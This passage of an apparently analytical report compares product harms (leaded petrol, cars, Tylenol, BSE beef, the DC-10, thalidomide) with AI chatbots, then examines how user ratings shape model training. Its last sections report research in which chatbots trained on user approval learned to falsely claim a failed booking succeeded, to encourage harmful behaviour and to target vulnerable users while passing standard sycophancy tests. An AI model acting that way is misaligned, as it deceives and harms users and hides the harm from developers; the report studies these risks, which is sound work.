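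The companies also claimed that they had no alternative to lead. Kovarik shows that their own researchers knew of several, including alcohol and benzene. In October 1921, two months before he discovered the effect of lead, Midgley drove a car fuelled by a mixture of petrol and alcohol to an engineering meeting. But lead cost only about a penny a gallon and was much more profitable. Kovarik thinks that some historians made a serious mistake by accepting the companies' claim. The alternatives may have cost drivers more than lead, but their existence shows that the companies had misled the conference.

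The public outcry led companies to make the manufacture of tetraethyl lead less dangerous, which dealt with the harm that had made the news. But the exhaust fumes remained, and far more people breathed them than had ever worked at Bayway.

### What could a driver have noticed?

A driver who filled up with Ethyl in 1927 would probably have noticed that the engine knocked less and pulled better on hills. The driver would not have noticed the lead in the exhaust, because lead has no colour, smell or taste. An advertisement in *Life* magazine that year listed the fuel's benefits without mentioning lead. A child who had absorbed lead might be restless or do a little worse at school, but parents could easily attribute that to something else.

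Supporters of leaded gasoline treated the lack of complaints as evidence that it was safe. Midgley said that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled it for over a year with no reports of ill effects. At the 1925 conference, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of use should have brought some suspected poisonings to light. He did not disclose that he was a consultant for the Ethyl Corporation. His argument might have been reasonable for a fuel that poisoned people within hours, but it was very weak for one that might harm them slowly. A doctor who had treated 39 of the Bayway workers told the conference that some had lead in their bodies but no symptoms, so there might be many other victims whom nobody had examined.

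In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction, which proved accurate.

Even a driver who knew all this had little to gain from being the only one to switch fuels. Suppose a city has 100,000 cars that each release the same amount of lead, and the lead spreads evenly through the air. A driver who switches to unleaded petrol reduces their family's exposure by 0.001%. If unleaded petrol costs more or makes the engine knock, a selfish driver will keep buying leaded, and even a generous one may decide that campaigning for a ban would do more good.

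Widespread use also made the harm harder for scientists to detect. Once everyone had been breathing lead for years, researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and a typical amount of lead in the blood could look natural. The geochemist Clair Patterson came across the problem while trying to date the Earth, when lead from the air, his equipment and his hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and wanted the journal to print it so that others could refute it. Later studies of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported Patterson.

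### How the lead came out

Health was only one reason the United States phased out leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and car makers planned to meet them with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Lead ruins the metal inside a converter, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it had much less reason to defend lead.

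The health case developed at the same time but met more resistance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on health grounds in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that few studies then supported it, and that the official who drafted the rule had trouble finding scientists willing to back it publicly. The Ethyl Corporation sued and at first won. In 1976 the full appeals court sided with the EPA. It ruled that the law allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, which was close to what Henderson had asked for half a century earlier.

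Stronger evidence later came from Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren because teeth show past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after he took account of differences such as family background. As refiners removed lead from petrol, the average lead level in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles that year, more than 70 years after the deaths at Bayway.

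Other countries took longer. As sales fell in rich countries, manufacturers of the additive marketed it more heavily in poorer ones. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN agency and its partners began campaigning against it. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The estimate depends on assumptions about how lead affects whole populations, and UNEP was describing its own success, but the fall in blood lead is strong evidence that the phase-out greatly reduced exposure.

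### Anger over cars in the 1920s

The danger of cars was obvious without scientific research. By 1923, around 17,000 or 18,000 people a year were dying in US motor accidents, the historian Peter Norton says in *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and many were children. Cities put up monuments to the children killed, and safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons.

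In the early 1920s, most city people thought that streets belonged to everyone and that a driver who went fast was responsible for the consequences. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians, according to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have devices that limited them to 25 miles an hour. A car that could go no faster would have lost much of its advantage over a streetcar or a horse. Car dealers and other local businesses paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it.

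The Cincinnati vote frightened the industry into trying to change how people thought about accidents. Its most useful word was "jaywalker". A "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and in one New York parade a slow-moving Ford repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. After Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, the police often blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them. An official of the local automobile club said ridicule worked better than any other method.

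The industry also influenced the evidence that newspapers published. A national association of car manufacturers sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and returned statistics on who was at fault. Before the first form came back, its spokesman had already said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic judge had noticed that it was becoming fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70–90% of accidents, and he suspected that this was a "smoke screen" for the industry's failings.

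Some of the safety advice was sensible, since pedestrians who looked before crossing were less likely to die. But the campaign also encouraged people to see dead pedestrians as careless, which gave them less reason to demand slower cars. Factory owners had already used posters of a clumsy worker called "Otto Nobetter" to make employees feel responsible for industrial accidents, and Midgley had similarly blamed workers at the lead plants. Tobacco companies later told courts that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them, while still telling the public that those risks were unproven.

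By 1930 most Americans agreed that busy streets were mainly for vehicles. Norton shows that views had changed and that the industry had campaigned to change them, but it is harder to say how much the campaign caused the change. More people were buying cars, and a new driver might well start to see pedestrians as a nuisance. Fast traffic itself also drove people off the streets. Norton acknowledges that favourable coverage of cars in Los Angeles newspapers may have reflected what readers already thought.

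### Safer cars and more driving

For the next few decades, safety campaigns concentrated on careless drivers and pedestrians. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that car makers could prevent many injuries by changing their designs. He pointed out that people in a crash were often hurt when they hit a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard. Manufacturers could make those impacts less harmful even when the driver had caused the crash.

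Nader's most famous example was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said could easily go out of control. A 1972 government study found that it handled about as well as similar cars, so he may have been wrong about the Corvair. His general argument had more lasting influence, and General Motors accidentally helped it by hiring private detectives to investigate his personal life. The company's president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. Congress passed a law that year allowing the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. Early standards required features such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash.

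The United States recorded about 5.5 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1966 and about 1.1 in 2019, while the distance people drove more than tripled. But the rate had already fallen from about 22 in 1923 to its 1966 level, by roughly 3% a year, much the same as the average after 1966. Better roads, traffic lights and medical care helped in both periods, so the long-term trend doesn't prove that the 1966 vehicle safety law worked. The rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s, though, and the law may have helped restart the decline.

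Studies of particular safety features give better evidence. The US road safety regulator estimated that these features, mainly seat belts and airbags, saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer would take more risks and cancel out the benefit. Most later research found that any increase in risk-taking was too small to cancel it out.

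People outside the car have benefited less consistently from safety improvements. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Buyers have good reason to want an airbag, but much less reason to pay for a bonnet that injures pedestrians less severely. A falling death rate per mile can hide this difference because it combines the deaths of drivers, passengers and pedestrians.

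### Changing the product or using it less

Regulators removed lead from petrol and made crashes less deadly by changing what manufacturers could sell, and people kept driving. Changing the product did much less for smokers, because filters and light brands lowered the readings from smoking machines without necessarily lowering the dose that people inhaled. Blood tests and counts of road deaths were better measures of progress than machine readings because they recorded what was happening to people.

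These three products show that use can take a long time to fall, whether the harm is hidden, disputed or obvious. We can't use them to estimate how often visible harm fails to reduce use, because they are well known partly for causing harm for so long.

| | Cigarettes | Leaded petrol | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm to cause wide public alarm | Lung cancer, in studies from the early 1950s | Workers' deaths at Bayway in 1924 | Street deaths, especially in the 1920s |
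| Who bore the harm | Mainly smokers, but also people around them | Factory workers, then the general public and especially children | At first mainly pedestrians in cities, later also many drivers and passengers |
| How long it took to appear | Usually decades | Days for some workers, years for the public | No time at all |
| Reassurance offered | Industry research, filters and "light" brands | An official study, a lack of reported illness and a name that left out lead | Campaigns that blamed careless pedestrians and drivers |
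| Peak of US use | 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 | About 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s | No lasting peak |
| What reduced the harm | Publicity, higher prices and smoke-free laws | Catalytic converters, limits on lead and bans | Better roads, medical care and safety standards for cars |

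## When has visible harm made people stop using a product?

Demand for a product can fall by a quarter or more within weeks of frightening news. This happened to Tylenol painkillers in 1982, the DC-10 airliner in 1989 and British beef in 1996. In each case people could easily buy something similar, and most of the lost demand came back within 15 months.

### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reports that Tylenol's share of the US painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, then climbed back to nearly 29% within a year.

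Tylenol's market share fell partly because Johnson & Johnson took the capsules off sale, recalling 31 million bottles. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) puts the recalled products at 35–40% of the Tylenol line. If every capsule buyer had switched to another brand and everyone else had stayed, Tylenol's share would have fallen only to about 22%. Its share fell further, so many people must also have avoided the tablets, which nobody had poisoned, although some shops may have stopped selling those too.

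In a survey for Johnson & Johnson, 87% of Tylenol users said they realised the maker wasn't responsible for the deaths, but 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future. They would lose very little by switching, because any drug company could sell the same active ingredient. Suppose a dose of Tylenol is worth 10 cents more to someone than a dose of a rival brand, and they count a fatal dose as a loss of $1 million. By the formula (*B* − *A*) / *L* from the start of this report, they should switch if they think the chance of a dose being fatal is above one in ten million.

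Johnson & Johnson had capsules in triple-sealed packages on sale within about ten weeks. It also gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each and sent its sales staff to reassure doctors and pharmacists. Because it did all this at around the same time, nobody can say how much the packaging contributed to the recovery. Frequent users were more willing to return than occasional ones. The surveys made the outlook seem worse than it was. The head of the Tylenol division suspected this when he complained to Moore that consumer research measured attitudes and not behaviour.

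The new packages did not remove the danger completely. In 1986 another woman died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the capsules. Her mother called this "three years too late", according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*. Customers had gone back to the capsules, but that was not good evidence that the capsules were safe.

### British beef

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE, or "mad cow disease", and a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. Beef consumption fell quickly. It was 20% lower than a year earlier in the four weeks to 7 April and 27% lower in the four weeks to 2 June, according to a minister's answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Beef consumption*, 1996).

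By late September, households were still buying 19% less beef than just before the announcement, according to figures in Hansard (1996). The average price they paid per kilo had fallen by only about 2%, so discounts can't explain much of the recovery by then. Supermarkets had halved some prices in the spring, but only to clear their stocks.

*Beef goes back on dinner table* (Arthur, 1997) reported that beef sales in June 1997 were 0.6% higher than in June 1995. The agriculture minister had expected a permanent decline, according to The Independent's *Beef sales 'never likely to make full recovery'*. McDonald's, Burger King and some schools had started using British beef again in June 1997, which raised the figure.

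The sales totals did not show that some buyers had not come back. Bentley reported in *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook* that Tesco's fresh beef sales fell by more than half but returned to their earlier level within eight months. The industry's marketing body admitted that fewer people were buying beef, but those who did were buying more. Beefburger sales were still down 46% from a year earlier, while total beef volume was down about 15%.

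Burton, Young and Cromb (1999), in *Meat consumers' long-term response to perceived risks associated with BSE*, used the purchases of about 10,000 households and a count of newspaper articles about BSE to try to separate the scare's effect on demand from the effects of prices, seasons and advertising. They estimated that the scare cut beef's share of household spending on meat by 13 percentage points in April 1996, and by an average of 10 points from April to August. The money went to pork, lamb and poultry, and they found little good evidence that people ate less meat overall.

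They also estimated a lasting loss of about 5 points. This estimate is less certain because their data ended only a year after the announcement and their model assumed that part of each article's effect would never fade. An earlier study by two of the researchers tested that assumption on data up to 1995 and found that it fitted well. The strong sales of June 1997 don't rule out a lasting loss, because one month of sales by weight doesn't show what share of spending beef would have had without the scare.

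The change may have been bigger over a longer period. Velásquez and Ferguson (2025), in *From meat to plant-based products?*, compared 19 European countries between 1980 and 2020. They estimated that after a country's first BSE case, beef consumption fell by an average of 7% relative to poultry and 29% relative to cereals. But beef consumption would also fall relative to cereals if people ate more cereals, and changes in diet and farm policy over so many years could easily affect the results.

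In studies reviewed by the same paper, demand took between 18 months and five years to recover in countries that had outbreaks in the early 1990s, while outbreaks after 2000 typically affected demand for only a few weeks. Japan was an exception, with a lasting fall after 2001. People may have trusted the later safety controls, or they may have got used to news about BSE, and the length of the recovery doesn't show which.

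The beef case suggests that people don't react only to immediate harm. The disease takes years to appear, and no patient could identify the meal that caused it. People learned of the link from the government's announcement. The long delay also made it hard to judge when beef was safe again. A Tesco spokesman told Bentley that "people have seen that the streets aren't full of bodies", which was poor evidence about such a slow disease. Defenders of leaded petrol had made the same mistake in 1925. Shoppers had better reasons to return, because the government had barred older cattle, the most likely to be infectious, from the food supply.

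Falling sales did not hurt everyone who sold beef. Tesco said the BSE crisis had cost it nothing, and it probably made money because other meats became more expensive. *BSE crisis cost £1bn in first year* (Tasker, 1998) reported a government-commissioned estimate that subsidies reduced an £806 million loss in beef sales to £81 million. The subsidies protected farms and jobs, but they also shielded the industry from much of the financial effect of its customers' reaction.

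### Flying on the DC-10

In July 1989, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after its tail engine broke apart and disabled the controls. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, used reservations from travel agencies in five states to see whether people then avoided DC-10s. In the first few weeks, more than a third of travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings had recovered to within 10% of the expected level, and the airlines do not seem to have cut fares to win passengers back.

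An earlier DC-10 crash, in Chicago in May 1979, killed 273 people, and the US aviation regulator grounded every DC-10 in the country. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, compared airlines' market shares before and after the crash and found no detectable resistance to the plane less than a year later. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, notes that the comparison covered six months on either side of the crash, so it could easily have missed passengers avoiding the plane for a few weeks after it returned to service.

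Investors reacted more strongly in 1979 than passengers did. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its stock-market value in the four days after the crash and another 10% when the regulator grounded the plane. One economist took this as evidence that market forces can make manufacturers invest in safety. Rose thinks investors may have been responding to the regulator, which could make the company pay for expensive changes. The 1989 crash supports her view, because the regulator didn't ground the plane and the share price didn't clearly fall.

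Passengers who returned to the DC-10 after two months may have had good reason to. In 1979–86, passengers on US domestic jets had about a 1 in 7.4 million chance of dying on a flight. Rose points out that people who already expect an occasional crash may have no reason to change their opinion of an airline or aircraft when one happens. But people who didn't know which aircraft they were booking would also have returned to the DC-10, so we can't tell from bookings whether passengers had judged the risk well.

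### Thalidomide

Customers did not end the use of thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

A woman who took thalidomide could not have seen the danger for herself. The drug damaged a baby's limbs only if she took it during about two weeks early in pregnancy, so many women used it and had healthy children. Those whose children were affected found out months later, and a single family could not tell whether the drug was the cause. Doctors could find the connection because they saw several babies with a defect that had been extremely rare.

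In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, that he suspected the drug was causing birth defects. A newspaper reported his suspicion within days, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany before the end of the month. The British distributor followed in December. Thalidomide stayed on sale in Canada until the following spring. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety.

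Pregnant women would presumably have stopped taking thalidomide once they knew of the harm, but the withdrawal came so soon after the news that sales figures can't confirm this. The withdrawal also protected people who had missed the news. Tylenol's 1982 recall did too, so even in the best-known case of customers abandoning a product, people stopped using it partly because the maker removed it.

### Five features that might explain the difference

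The table compares these products with cigarettes, leaded petrol and cars.

| Product | Does the user bear the harm? | How soon does it appear? | Can people trace it to the product? | Is there a close substitute? | Is use habitual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol capsules | Yes | Within hours | Yes, by testing the capsules | Yes, other painkillers | For some users |
| British beef | Yes | After years | Only through scientific research | Yes, other meats | Yes |
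| DC-10 | Yes | At once | Yes | Often, another aircraft | No |
| Thalidomide | Mainly the user's child | After months | Only by comparing many births | Yes, other sedatives | For some users |
| Cigarettes | Mostly | After decades | Only through scientific research | Not for nicotine, at first | Yes, and addictive |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly other people | After years | Only through scientific research | Few at the pump | Yes |
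| Cars | Both users and others | At once | Yes, though people disputed the blame | Not for many journeys | Yes |

The best-supported explanation for why people stopped using a product is that they had a close substitute. Tylenol, beef and the DC-10 all had one, while smokers and most drivers had to give up much more to stop. The beef study found that the money people stopped spending on beef went to other meats. But a substitute doesn't help people who don't know they need one, as thalidomide shows. A substitute that only seems safer can also keep people using a harmful product, as "light" cigarettes did.

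People also need to be able to connect the harm to the product. In all three cases where demand fell, an authority made that connection publicly. For beef, a government announcement was enough, even though no one had traced a particular illness to a particular meal. But traceable harm isn't sufficient, because everyone in the 1920s knew that cars were killing pedestrians and people kept buying cars.

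There is much weaker evidence that the speed of the harm matters. Beef sales collapsed over a disease that takes years to develop, and car sales grew even though crashes killed people immediately. Quick harm probably helps people discover a danger, but these cases don't show that people who already know about a danger respond more to quick harm than to slow harm.

Selfish customers, at least, should also be more likely to leave when a product harms them than when it harms others. The customers who left in these cases were all worried about themselves or their families. But this isn't a proper test of the idea, because no product in the table both harms mainly strangers and is easy to replace. The QuitGPT boycott shows that some people will leave over conduct that didn't injure them when a similar product is available, although they may have been only a small share of ChatGPT's users.

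The role of habit is also still uncertain. Many families eat beef out of habit, yet they cut back within weeks. Habit may do more to bring people back to a product than to stop them leaving. Frequent Tylenol users were more willing to return to it, which fits that idea, but they may simply have liked Tylenol more.

Seven products are too few to separate the effects of the five features. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and these products could cover at most seven. The table also leaves out how severe the harm is and how much publicity it gets, either of which could matter more than any feature it includes.

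### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Tylenol partly because its sales fell so far. Studies that start with a list of accidents find much weaker reactions. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined how fatal crashes affected US airlines, using 74 crashes between 1962 and 1985, according to Rose. Before deregulation in 1978, a crash had little or no effect on demand for the airline involved. After 13 later crashes, airlines lost an average of 10–15% of one month's traffic over four months, or roughly 3% a month, and even that could have been chance.

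Painkillers show a similar pattern. After the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, people poisoned several other brands. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that the makers suffered no significant stock-market losses, except after Tylenol was poisoned again in 1986. He attributes the exception to Tylenol being the leading brand, with more reputation to lose. Looking only at Tylenol would therefore lead us to overestimate how much a poisoning usually costs a company.

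Cigarettes and leaded petrol are just as unrepresentative in the other direction. A fairer test would be to list every serious safety warning in an industry, including the forgotten ones, and measure demand after each.

### How AI compares

A chatbot can cause very different kinds of harm, so it has no single score on these features.

| Feature | A wrong answer that is soon exposed | Slow emotional dependence | An image that injures a non-user |
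|---|---|---|---|
| User bears the harm | Usually | Yes | No |
| Appears quickly | Yes | No | Yes, once other people see it |
| Traceable to the product | Usually | With difficulty | Only if something identifies the generator |
| Close substitute | A rival chatbot, a search engine or doing the work oneself | Rivals, though they lack the shared history | Other image generators |
| Habitual | Often | Yes | Unclear |

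Among AI's harms, wrong answers that users soon discover most resemble the cases where demand fell. A programmer whose code crashes can try another chatbot in minutes. In the experiments described earlier, people relied less on an AI after seeing that its answers were wrong. But most of these mistakes do far less harm than a poisoned capsule or a plane crash, so even people who respond sensibly may just correct the error and keep using the AI.

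Emotional dependence on a chatbot is closer to smoking, because the people it harms are unlikely to quit quickly. It may develop over months, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night can't easily tell whether it is making them lonelier or helping them cope. A rival chatbot may also be a poor replacement for a companion that remembers years of conversations. The comparison is limited, though, because the harm from cigarettes is much better established and some people may benefit from a chatbot's company.

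If users of an image generator don't care about the people its images harm, the speed of the harm and the number of substitutes hardly affect whether they stop using it. A woman who learned that thalidomide could injure her baby had a strong reason to stop taking it, but someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a stranger may want the very image that harms the victim. Grok's maker restricted it while governments were investigating. Victims of other image generators may not know which company to complain to, since a picture passed around a school may have no label showing which generator made it.

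### Where the comparison fails

AI models change after release. People avoided the DC-10 in July 1989 and booked essentially the same plane in September, so researchers could compare the two periods. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so people who return after a scandal may be returning to a different product. Tylenol's customers could see the new seals, while chatbot users usually have to trust the company's claim that a problem has been fixed. An update can also make a model worse without any visible sign.

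A single AI product also serves many purposes. A shopper could give up beefburgers and keep buying steak, and the industry could see the difference in its sales. When a person gives up only one use of a chatbot, the company would have to search its conversation records to find the change.

People who stop using one company's AI model can switch to a similar one from a rival and still rely on AI. Likewise, in the older cases, people who avoided the DC-10 mostly seem to have taken other planes, and people who avoided beef ate other meat. Some estimates suggest that airline crashes put people off flying altogether, but Rose doubts them. We therefore can't tell from these cases how readily people would give up AI itself.

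In the older cases, as with chatbots, switching products protected people only if the alternative lacked the same fault. Pork did not carry BSE, so people who switched to it from beef avoided that risk. But someone could also poison other companies' capsules, as later cases showed, so Tylenol users who switched to a rival's capsules were less protected than they may have thought.

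## What do ratings and continued use tell an AI developer about harm?

Ratings and continued use can help a developer find faults that users notice and dislike. They are a poor guide to harms that users enjoy or do not notice, and training models on these signals can make such harms more common. Users rated conversations with Claude more favourably than average when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions.

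### How ratings train a model

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it further so that it gives the kind of answers people want. One common method uses a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, often a paid reviewer, picks the better one.
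3. The developer trains the preference model on many such choices, until it can give any answer a score for how much people would probably like it.
4. The chatbot writes new answers and the preference model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In the usual version, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

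probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a reviewer chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. The preference model learns scores that fit people's choices, including their mistakes. If reviewers often choose confident false answers because they can't tell they are false, those answers will get high scores.

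A thumbs-up is a different kind of evidence from a comparison between answers, because the user sees only one answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual training method can't use such ratings directly, but that newer methods can learn from separate sets of good and bad examples. These ratings cost the developer nothing and come from people with real requests.

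Ratings are usually only part of the training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight of each score affects how the chatbot behaves, so adding a new score can weaken the influence of the others.

### How usage figures affect decisions

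Feedback also influences which models a company releases. OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving a new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing model. It looks at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people choose when they see both, and patterns of use.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, but says the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

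Developers still relied on feedback in 2026, though less exclusively than before. In January, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reported that training now often included artificial examples based on a company's written principles, but that human feedback still played "a central role". The same month, OpenAI (2026) said that user feedback had directly shaped its GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models. Neither account gives the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much a thumbs-up changes a current model.

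### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied how people rated conversations that could harm them. They looked for three risks, which they called disempowerment potential. The AI might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might replace the user's moral judgement with its own, for example by calling their partner toxic. Or it might take over a personal decision, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

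The researchers first used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. The other two severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

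Many of these users may have been unharmed. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had done something they regretted. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

The analysis of approval used a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

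| Type of conversation | Approval compared with the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Higher, for all three risks |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the AI had distorted the user's moral judgement, often with regret | Much lower |
| Signs that the AI had distorted the user's actions, often with regret | Much lower |

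The low ratings in the last two rows are unsurprising because the researchers' instructions for identifying distorted actions relied heavily on users saying they regretted following the AI, and people who say that are unlikely to click thumbs up. The December sample contained no detected cases of distorted moral judgement, so the rating for that group may be based on few conversations.

The finding on users who adopted false beliefs is more informative. Some of these users had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted people over them. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to rate the conversation badly. A developer looking only at ratings would have counted these conversations as successes.

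### How much the ratings can prove

Some of the extra approval may be due to timing. Between December 2024 and October 2025, approval across all rated conversations rose from 72.8% to 83.7%, and risky conversations became more common. The researchers compared risky conversations with a single average for the whole period. Since risky conversations were more likely to come from the later months, they would have scored above that average even if users rated them no differently from other conversations in the same month. This could explain a gap of at most about four points.

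The ratings also can't show what users would have thought of a better answer. Someone who approved of an AI that took their side in a quarrel might have approved even more of one that helped them see the other side. And the researchers assessed whole conversations, so a thumbs up in a conversation that contained bad advice may have been for something else in it, such as a useful recipe.

The people who rate conversations choose to do so, and they all used one company's chatbot. The classifications are also uncertain. More than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level can decide whether a conversation counts as risky. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

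In months when mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations, a larger share of the mental health conversations were risky, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The mental health correlation is weak evidence that risky answers attract users, because the data cover only about 14 months and two things that both rise over that time will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

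### How an average can reward harm

Harmful conversations can get above-average ratings even when nobody likes being harmed. Suppose, for example, that 100 conversations harm the user, 80 of those users don't notice, and everyone leaves a rating.

| Harmful conversations | Number | Share rated up | Number rated up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User doesn't notice the harm | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| User notices the harm | 20 | 20% | 4 |
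| Total | 100 | 68% | 68 |

If 65% of all conversations get a thumbs-up, the harmful ones, at 68%, are rated above average. Training on these ratings would favour whatever the harmful conversations have in common, such as confident agreement with the user. The users who noticed the harm rated those conversations very badly, as a developer would hope, but there were too few of them to pull the rating below average.

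If *n* is the share of users who notice the harm, the harmful group's approval is 80% − (60% × *n*). It stays above 65% as long as fewer than a quarter of users notice. Helping more people notice would therefore make the ratings a better signal, even if it didn't prevent the harm.

People who notice a harm may also leave without rating anything. If half of the 20 did so, 66 of the 90 ratings would be thumbs-up, and approval would rise to 73%. The product would look better because some of its critics had left, much as Hirschman's declining school lost the parents most likely to complain.

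Comparing harmful answers with the average can also overstate how much training would reward them. If an honest answer would have earned 75% approval from the same 100 people, training that compared answers to the same request would favour honesty, even though the harmful answers earned above-average approval. Sharma and colleagues could not compare answers to the same request in their rated conversations.

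### Does a preference model correct the problem?

Sharma and colleagues came closer to that comparison by using a preference model. They had an AI generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead a chatbot to give a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

The researchers used a method called best-of-N, in which they took *N* of the answers, selected the one the preference model scored highest, and checked whether it was disempowering. A larger *N* gives the model more answers to choose from, so disempowering answers should be selected more often as *N* increases if the model tends to score them higher than other answers, and less often if it tends to score them lower.

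The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not strongly favor risky answers, though the thumbs ratings might suggest it would. But it didn't remove them either, even though harmless alternatives were often available. Sharma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to reduce the risk reliably.

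The conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The AI judge also sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on its users' approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and had other AI models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, they gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

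In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through. In another scenario, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

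The researchers first assumed that every user would reward such behaviour. They then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only 2% of users do so. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

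A developer could easily miss such concentrated harm. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2% (0.98^50). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

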